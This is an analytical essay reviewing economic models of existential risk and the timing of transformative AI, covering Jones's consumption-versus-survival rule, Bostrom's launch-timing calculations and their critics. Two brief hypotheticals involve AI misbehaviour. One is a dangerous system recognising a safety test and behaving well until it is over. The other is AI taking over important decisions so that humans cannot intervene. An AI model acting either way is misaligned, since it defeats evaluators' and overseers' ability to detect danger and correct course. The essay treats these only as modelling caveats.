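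In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of step risk, good policy makes speed safer because a single safety effort can cover several experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new pathogens protects people from every laboratory in the area. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this doesn't apply to equipment each laboratory has to buy for itself.

The effect of a pause also depends on how fast progress resumes. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start of his scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster. But a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. Both results assume ζ = 1. If catching up quickly makes each step more dangerous, the early pause could also raise the risk.

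### If policy fails or the danger never falls

The Kuznets argument also assumes that whoever sets policy weighs consumption against survival sensibly. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Carl Shulman replied that this assumed away most of the problem. Governments spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and greater wealth does not remove that fear. The Cold War supports his point, since Americans and Soviet citizens grew richer in the 1950s and 1960s while their governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

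Bad policy is not always a reason to slow down. If a government does too little at every level of technology, the hazard rate still depends only on the level, so moving faster still shortens the exposure. Delay helps when governments need time to respond, or when haste makes their decisions worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal.

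In a worse case, α is at least as large as β and the danger never falls. People could not reduce the hazard rate even by spending every gain from technology on safety. They would have to keep cutting their consumption until almost nothing was left. The speed of progress then doesn't affect whether a catastrophe eventually happens, but it can greatly affect when. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 1 percent it lasts 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain. Anyone who values the centuries before the catastrophe therefore has a good reason to go slowly.

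### Speeding some technologies and slowing others

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development* as an alternative to changing the pace of all technology. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

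Suppose a tool for designing pathogens arrives in year 10 and a reliable defence in year 20. The hazard rate is 1 percent a year while people have the tool but not the defence, and practically zero otherwise.

| Change | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 0.10 |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 0.05 |
| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 0.20 |
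| Only the tool twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 20 | 0.15 |
| Only the tool half as fast | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |
| Only the defence twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |

Speeding up both the tool and the defence halves the danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model predicts. Speeding up only the tool increases the danger, and this happens in practice if the defence depends on slow clinical trials or new laws. People can remove the danger entirely by making the defence arrive before the tool, either by hurrying the defence or by delaying the tool.

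Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones is harder in practice. An AI system that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* observes that the important question in such cases is whether defenders can use the system before harmful uses spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes sharing technologies widely when they favour defence and restricting them when they favour catastrophic attacks. It argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and in infrastructure such as power grids, where operators may leave known flaws in place for years because they can't shut the systems down.

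If that is right, better defences will reduce some risks and leave others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Defences can also create risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends developing protective technologies, but warns that a leading military power might attack early if it expected its rivals to acquire defences that would end its advantage.

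Any separation between useful and harmful knowledge may also be short-lived. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that it would probably disappear within a decade. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* replies that several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI may arrive soon. In the pathogen example, bringing the defence forward by one year relative to the tool reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.01, even if everyone eventually has both.

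## How much risk a benefit can justify

The pace that minimises the chance of catastrophe may not be the best one, because people also want the technology's benefits. The economist Charles Jones proposed a way to compare a chance of extinction with a rise in living standards in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

### When to stop

Jones imagines that society can switch an advanced AI on and later switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces extinction at a hazard rate h. After T years, consumption has risen from C₀ to C = C₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. The survivors then consume C every year forever, with no further growth or danger.

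Let u(C) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption C, with death counting as zero. To maximise expected welfare, a planner picks the T that makes e^(−hT) × u(C) largest.

Running the AI for one more year brings a chance h of losing everything, so its expected cost is h × u(C). The benefit is a proportional rise of g in consumption, which is worth g × C × u′(C), where u′(C) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should continue while the benefit exceeds the cost and stop when they are equal. Rearranging that equality gives

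V(C) = u(C) / [C × u′(C)] = g / h.

V is the *value of a year of life*, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. Economists commonly estimate that Americans value preventing one death at around $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Jones divides this by yearly consumption per person, which he takes as about $40,000.

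Suppose the AI produces growth of 10 percent a year at a hazard rate of 1 percent, so that g/h is 10. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until V has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which in the Kuznets models measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

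| γ | Years of use at 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction | Years of use at 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

At a hazard rate of 2 percent, g/h is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. Curvature doesn't affect this first decision. With 10 percent growth and V at 6, at least some use of the AI is justified if the hazard rate is below about 1.7 percent a year, and none if it is higher.

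### Why curvature matters so much

With logarithmic utility, V equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of C, where today's consumption is 1. V therefore reaches 10 when C is e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, V equals 7C − 1, which reaches 10 when C is only 11/7, or about 1.57.

The difference comes from how much wealth can raise utility. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/C, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Somebody gambling on infinite wealth would risk 6 units to gain 1, and should refuse if the chance of death were above one in seven. Even that limit is too high, because people would get richer without the gamble. In a second model, Jones assumes 2 percent growth without AI and finds that a planner with γ = 2 would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 7 percent in return for infinite consumption. With γ = 3, the limit is 2.6 percent.

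Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the same planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction if the benefit were large enough. Jones finds this unappealing. The simple model also gives strange results. If engineers halved the hazard rate to 0.5 percent, the planner would run the AI for 140 years instead of 40. Consumption would reach about 1.2 million times today's level, and the chance of extinction would rise from 33 to 50 percent. We have no evidence about what anyone would give up for the last thousandfold of that increase.

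*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that most estimates of individual risk aversion put γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use as their central estimate. At that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of use and an 8 percent chance of extinction, which is still a lot of risk but far less than one in three.

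Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year under AI instead of 1.75 percent without it, at a discount rate of 3 percent. The planner would accept 45 percent with logarithmic utility but only 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5. Most of the strictness comes from the starting level of consumption, which they measure in multiples of bare subsistence. Their results fit a level of about 47,000, as if a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's value of 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. V therefore matters as much as the curvature, and it is easier to check against how people behave.

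The ceiling on utility may not be fixed, because new products could raise it. Tom Houlden (2024) credits this point to Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends Jones's work. A person with unlimited money today can probably live better than one a thousand years ago, because money can now buy antibiotics. If AI invents things that no amount of money can buy today, the ceiling rises, and so does the risk worth taking.

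### If the danger keeps rising

Jones holds the hazard rate constant, which doesn't fit a technology that grows more dangerous as it improves. The following extension is not his. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1 percent a year and rises by 0.02 percentage points each year, while growth stays at 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner stops when

(6 + 0.1T) × (0.01 + 0.0002T) = 0.1.

The solution is about 16 years instead of 40. Consumption is by then 4.9 times today's, and the total risk is about 17 percent.

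A rising hazard lowers the value of life at which the planner should stop, while growth raises the value of life toward that threshold. With logarithmic utility, V rises slowly, so a slightly lower threshold makes the stopping date much earlier. The running time therefore falls by more than half, even though the hazard rate at the stopping point is only 1.3 percent. With γ = 2, V rises quickly, and the same increase in danger shortens the running time only from 4.5 years to a little under four.

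The planner in this example can see the hazard rate rising and can stop at any moment. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if AI has taken over the important decisions and nobody can intervene. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth makes the danger climb in a straight line. Extinction is then certain eventually, and doubling the growth rate shortens humanity's expected lifespan by about 29 percent. With γ at 1.5 or 2, a planner would refuse to start unless the link between consumption and danger were almost zero. (Their high value of life contributes to that result as well.)

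### Technologies that lengthen life

Extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, but extra years of life do not lose it in the same way. An AI that can speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. In Jones's second model, a planner chooses once between never adopting AI and adopting it permanently, with the whole risk of extinction coming at the start. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner would accept these risks for growth of 10 percent:

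| γ | If AI only raises consumption | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". To an individual, a 1 percent chance of dying this year is equally bad whether the cause would be disease or AI. If AI lowers a person's risk of dying from disease this year by half a percentage point but adds a half-point risk of being killed by AI, their chance of surviving the year does not change.

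Giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious if AI only makes people richer. With γ = 2 and the prospect of infinite consumption, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future places a very high value on the additional people.

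That 91 percent depends heavily on the permanently faster population growth. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling the length of life doubles the population, and the limit in that case is 50 percent. Both figures assume that a larger population is better in proportion to its size and that nothing except AI could halve the death rate. If ordinary medicine would halve it a few decades later, the benefit of AI is limited to the decades in between. People now alive have their own reasons to care about those decades, which Bostrom's calculations address.

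### Why rich and poor should disagree

The rule gives different answers for rich and poor people because a year of life is worth more years of consumption to someone who is rich. With γ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption has a V of 2.5, and a person with twice the average has a V of 13. If both could expect 10 percent growth, the poorer person should be willing to start the AI at a hazard rate of up to 4 percent a year, and the richer person at up to about 0.8 percent.

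Poor countries would therefore have more reason than rich ones to accept the danger, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an interview with Jones published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. This is true only if the growth reaches them. A farm worker whose income stays the same while American incomes grow by 10 percent takes on the same risk of extinction without benefiting.

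Jones suspects that the people who make the decision, such as founders of AI companies, may tolerate much more risk than the average person, even though they are rich and by this reasoning should be unusually careful. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about company heads and political leaders, whose careers suggest an exceptional willingness to take risks.

### Paying to reduce the risk

So far the planner has taken the hazard as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much people should pay to reduce it. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per capita of about $85,000.

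That would be the right price if money could reliably remove the danger. To allow for money that achieves little, Jones models a single risk that strikes at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety during those years, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones cautiously assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a value of 180 years of consumption for the rest of an average American's life. Multiplying these figures gives 0.018, or spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

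In Jones's main case, reducing the risk is more expensive. The risk is again 1 percent, but spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only to 0.67 percent. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, although Jones does not suggest that this was the right amount.

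Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. These results all give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population nearly doubles the best level of spending in the main case, to 29.5 percent of GDP.

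The argument that even selfish people should spend heavily on reducing the danger is convincing. The exact percentages are much less convincing, because nobody knows how effective the spending would be. At current American GDP, 15.8 percent is more than $4.5 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could use even a small fraction of that well. In the slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones makes the more modest claim that spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is easy to justify.

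### Pausing before use

Most of the Covid "spending" was economic activity that people went without. Delaying a technology similarly means going without its benefits for a time to gain safety, and Houlden's post adds delay to Jones's first model.

Houlden first assumes that when the AI is off, the economy grows at 2 percent a year rather than not growing, as Jones had assumed, so stopping the AI sacrifices less. If utility is nearly logarithmic and the AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the best length of time to use it falls from 37 years to 15, and the chance of extinction falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

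Houlden also considered whether to pause for six months first if doing so would lower the hazard rate from 1 percent a year to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, this time assuming growth of 30 percent a year under AI. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The largest gain was 3.27 percent in the value of the future, and some of the losses were around 0.4 percent.

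Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard rate falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if the danger fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had settled on the best answer among nearby options and missed better ones further away. New code found worthwhile pauses that the first version had overlooked. The old table is still in the post, so readers who quote it will understate the case for waiting.

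Recalculating from the assumptions Houlden describes, with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, favours pausing more than either set of original results does. A six-month pause that cuts the hazard rate by a tenth raises welfare by about 0.2 percent. If the hazard rate falls by 10 percent for each year of waiting, the best pause lasts about 14 years. At this curvature, the planner gains little from extra wealth, so delaying it does little harm.

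The 14-year figure is no more reliable than the assumption that waiting makes AI safer at a steady rate. Houlden doubts that a pause would do this without investment in safety research. The calculation also leaves out any danger from the pause itself.

### Objections to the model

Jones says that his hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", and small changes in the other numbers can also reverse his results. In his 2025 paper, he puts American consumption at $56,000 a person instead of $40,000. Dividing $250,000 by the newer figure lowers V from 6 to about 4.5, which is below the g/h of 5 in the 2 percent case. With logarithmic utility, the planner who would never have switched the AI on now runs it for more than five years and accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction over that period. Conversely, if AI raised growth to only 5 percent, a hazard rate of 1 percent would rule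 it out at Jones's original V.

The rule is still useful for testing whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Anyone who expects 10 percent growth, accepts a V of 6 and wants to go ahead must also believe the hazard rate is below 1.7 percent a year. Many people who expect very fast growth from AI have also estimated the danger, so they can check whether their growth forecasts and danger estimates are compatible.

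Another objection is that Jones's first model leaves out the possibility of a future population much larger than today's, and anything lost in extinction beyond the welfare of individuals. It treats extinction as the loss of a population that would otherwise have stayed the same size forever. The number of people and the discount rate multiply both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out. A planner who cares about a thousand future generations therefore stops on the same day as one who cares only about the present, because the higher consumption would also last for all thousand generations.

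Jones points out that his model treats 10 percent of people dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think the second is much worse, because the survivors of the first can have children and rebuild. Growiec and Prettner add the evolutionary argument that reproduction insures a species against individual deaths but not against everyone dying at once.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), tries to build this aversion into the mathematics by assuming that extra population, like extra consumption, adds less value the more there already is. In a case where the acceptable risk is 30 percent in Jones's version, it is 8 percent in harsimony's most cautious version but 36 percent in a logarithmic one, so the answer depends on how strong the aversion is. The exercise is exploratory, but it suggests that Jones finds large risks acceptable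 for longer lives in good part because he treats twice as many people as twice as good.

The model also assumes that nothing else ever threatens humanity once the AI is off. If stopping instead left a constant hazard rate, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Adding a background danger that AI can't affect changes the result little, because it works like a higher discount rate and cancels out. The result does change if AI would remove that danger.

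Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year from causes other than AI, and that adopting AI would permanently eliminate that risk. Leaving aside any gain in consumption, a planner with a 2 percent discount rate should accept a one-off extinction risk of nearly 5 percent from adopting AI. That is about as much as Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept for 10 percent growth. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the acceptable risk rises to 50 percent. Advocates of speed who care about the distant future can therefore argue better from safety than from wealth, provided they can show that AI would remove the other dangers and that nothing slower or less risky could do the same.

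## How long people now alive should wait

Jones's planner decides whether to use a dangerous AI and for how long. Bostrom asks when to launch one. He counts only people alive now, and his simplest models consider only how long they live. In these models, a launch either kills everyone or leads to medicine that keeps people as healthy as young adults. Safety research may make a later launch less dangerous, but some people will die before it happens.

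### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, and if medicine kept everyone at that rate permanently, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

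(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

At a risk of 96 percent, launching gives a life expectancy of 56 years, which is the average of a 96 percent chance of dying at once and a 4 percent chance of living for many centuries. In the comments below the online version of his paper, Bostrom says it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable" on this basis, because the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises. The result also depends on how many years of life AI would add. If it added only 20, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks up to 33 percent.

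The 97 percent figure also isn't enough to decide when to launch, because launching now can be much better than never launching and still be much too early. If the risk is 50 percent today and safety research cuts it by about a tenth each year, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Launching in nine and a half years gives about 900, even after accounting for the people who die in the meantime.

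### The rule for waiting

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Here m0 is 1/40, or 0.025, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. Let p be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and k the yearly rate at which safety research lowers that risk. When k is 0.1, the risk falls by slightly under 10 percent a year.

Suppose people are considering whether to wait one more year. The risk falls by about kp, so that many more people, as a share of the population, can expect to survive the launch. People also live through the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400, or m1, of the life that a successful launch would give them. Against this, a share m0 of the population dies during the year, and a fraction 1 − p of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gains and losses are equal when

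kp + m1 = m0(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

If the risk starts at p0 and p0 is higher than p*, the best wait is (1/k) × ln(p0/p*) years. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the results are:

| k | Launch when risk falls to | Wait | Share of people who die waiting | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Already below 69% | None | 0% | 700 years |
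| 0.03 | 44% | 4 years | 10% | 710 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% | 900 years |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6 years | 15% | 1,110 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years | 7% | 1,270 years |

The longest waits come from middling rates of progress. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.01, a year of research saves about 0.5 percent of people from dying in the launch, but 2.5 percent die of other causes that year. An immediate launch would have saved half of them, so waiting isn't worth it. At k = 1, research removes most of the danger within three years, which leaves little reason to wait longer. In between, each year of research saves enough people to justify waiting, but it takes many years to make the launch reasonably safe. From the same starting risk, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when k is about 0.08.

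Bostrom credits an earlier timing model to Binder (2021), whose rule has almost the same form. Binder's rule maximises the chance that humanity survives and launches a safe system. Ordinary deaths don't affect that chance, so the only danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first, which has a yearly probability δ. After T years, the chance of success is e^(−δT) × (1 − p), which is highest when p has fallen to δ/(δ + k). If δ is 0.1 percent and k is 0.1, people should launch when the risk reaches 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 39 years. At Bostrom's death rate, more than 60 percent of people now alive would have died by then. The wait is 30 years longer than under Bostrom's rule because Binder's doesn't count those deaths.

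Bostrom's constant death rate, however, makes short waits look deadlier than they are. At 2.5 percent a year, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next ten, but a constant rate makes their risk of death the same every year. Using 0.76 percent in the rule, with k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, lowers the launch risk from 19 to about 6 percent and lengthens the wait from 9.5 to nearly 21 years. That wait is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The best wait is somewhere between the two figures, so Bostrom's assumptions support longer waits than those in his tables.

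### Discounting, better lives and fear of death

With a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years of future life are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The waiting rule adds the discount rate to m0 + k in the denominator, so people should wait for the risk to fall further before launching.

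Life after a successful launch might also be better, which favours launching sooner. If each year were twice as good, the limit would rise from 44 to 72 percent. But a better life can shorten the wait only up to a point, because people must survive the launch to enjoy it. At k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, they should wait more than three years even if life afterwards were infinitely good.

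Discounting the future can favour either delay or an early launch. If only length of life matters, it favours delay because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting also gives people a reason to want that life sooner. In Bostrom's tables, if life after the launch is twice as good and a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

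Bostrom then allows for aversion to risk. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although their life expectancy would be the same either way. He represents this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from studies in health economics. These are his best waits as he adds each assumption to the ones before it:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
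|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| And life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When safety improves slowly, the best wait jumps from zero to 29 years and back to zero, so no single figure from that column is reliable. The middle column is steadier, but launching after the 8.4-year wait still carries a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

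A curvature of 0.26 is also quite mild. Someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a similar gamble with a 39 percent chance of immediate death. I suspect most people would find that absurd.

Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance of death to double their remaining years has a curvature of about 0.85. For that person, the highest acceptable risk of death from an immediate launch falls from 97 percent to about 42 percent, even without discounting.

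### Building quickly and pausing before launch

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system. He assumes that before then, researchers lower the eventual risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once the system is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. Under these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of work on the finished system cut the risk nearly in half, for example from 50 to 26 percent.

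For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause before launch ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years across Bostrom's eight schedules, and in half of them it is 1.3 years. If people can also speed up development, they often should. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, with safety improving by 5 percent a year until then. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years earlier than it would normally be finished. A year of research on the finished system lowers the risk more than a year of research beforehand, so Bostrom advises developing quickly and then pausing briefly.

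We can learn little from the exact lengths of these pauses, because 32 of the 44 recommended in Bostrom's main table for this model end exactly when one assumed phase of research gives way to a slower one. People should stop waiting when progress slows sharply, but nobody knows when that will be. The case for hurrying development also assumes that a finished system does no harm before its launch. If training is the dangerous step, as in Gan's model, developers who hurry take the main risk before the pause begins. Rivals may also make a pause impossible, and Bostrom lists many ways in which one could backfire.

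Changes in the ordinary death rate also affect how long people should wait. They would have less reason to wait if AI systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, and more reason if medicine improved. In one of Bostrom's schedules, with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. A commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because the benefit of an early launch is largely that it would prevent deaths that other medicine might prevent. Bostrom replied that advances in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would be good ways to make longer waits worthwhile.

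Safety tests let people adjust the length of the pause based on the results. In Bostrom's version, the true risk is equally likely to start at any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing it equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

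People can then launch early if a system passes several tests and hold back if it fails. In one schedule, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Expected welfare rises in every schedule, but by less than 4 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and rather uninformative. The benefit would be smaller if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

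### Old and young, sick and healthy

An average for the whole population hides large conflicts of interest between people of different ages and health. With k = 0.1 and only length of life at stake, a patient expected to live two more years should favour launching at any risk below 83 percent. A person with a 5 percent yearly death rate, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should wait until the risk falls to 33 percent. Healthy 20-year-olds already have about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so launching immediately would make them almost no safer. They should wait until the risk has nearly vanished or they are considerably older.

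People whose lives are going badly also have more reason to gamble, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

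*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Because the worse off generally do better from an early launch, giving them priority usually shortens the best wait. This assumes they would share in the benefits. If only a tenth of people received the new medicine and everyone else lived another 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. An immediate launch would then raise the average at any risk below 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk without benefiting.

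It is also unclear who counts as worse off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favors the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to people who have lived the fewest years favors the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim, although he has lived half as long.

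On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. This strengthens the case of the young for waiting. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and a successful launch would guarantee all 40. Counting only those years, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 37/40, or 7.5 percent. If the launch also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 54 percent. People over 70 have little to gain or lose on this view, so the interests of the young dominate and the best wait becomes much longer.

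Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view mistake the hardships of old age for a limit on the value of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people value their lives highly even when ill, but weaker evidence about the value of a thousand more years, which none of the patients had to consider.

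Concern for relatives may not settle the conflict either. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Bostrom suspects these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Whether life expectancy is the right measure

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion and worries that policymakers will act on it. He argues that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then disown it when challenged. Bostrom says in the online discussion that he would not endorse this restricted view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom has a point about the presentation, because Bostrom often states his comparison with surgery without limiting it to existing people.

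Haggstrom also points to cases in Bostrom's models where launching immediately is best despite a 95 percent risk. In Bostrom's tables, this happens only if safety never improves and people don't discount the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

A stronger criticism is that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. Haggstrom expects most people would think the question mad if they were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which a calculation of life expectancy cannot provide.

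Even a modest wish for humanity to continue can justify a much longer wait. In one commenter's example, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and people concerned only with their own lifespans should wait eight months. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, reducing it from 1,120 to 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so people can make the launch much safer by giving up a fairly small share of their own.

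The same commenter objected that the basic model cannot distinguish a chance of death for everyone from certain death for some. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. In the model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a launch that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Both give a life expectancy of 42 years, slightly more than without a launch, but almost everyone would regard the second as mass murder.

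The objection also applies at less extreme risks. In the case where people wait nine and a half years and launch at a 19 percent risk, the equivalent plan would kill about a fifth of the population to benefit the rest. Bostrom replied that choosing people to kill may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that such a plan leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both distinctions are reasonable, but his basic model includes neither, and they support the commenter's main point that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

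### Whether the waiting would ever end

This commenter also suspected that people who followed Bostrom's models would never launch, because they would postpone the launch again each year. Suppose they calculate today that they should wait three years. A year later, the average person alive still has 40 years left, because new people have been born, so the same calculation seems to give another three years.

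This doesn't happen while safety is improving, because the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk gets closer to that level every year. With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, people launch when the risk falls to 19 percent, after nine and a half years. After one year, the risk is 45 percent and eight and a half years remain. After five years, it is 30 percent and four and a half years remain. Births keep the death rate constant, so the target stays at 19 percent and the launch date does not move.

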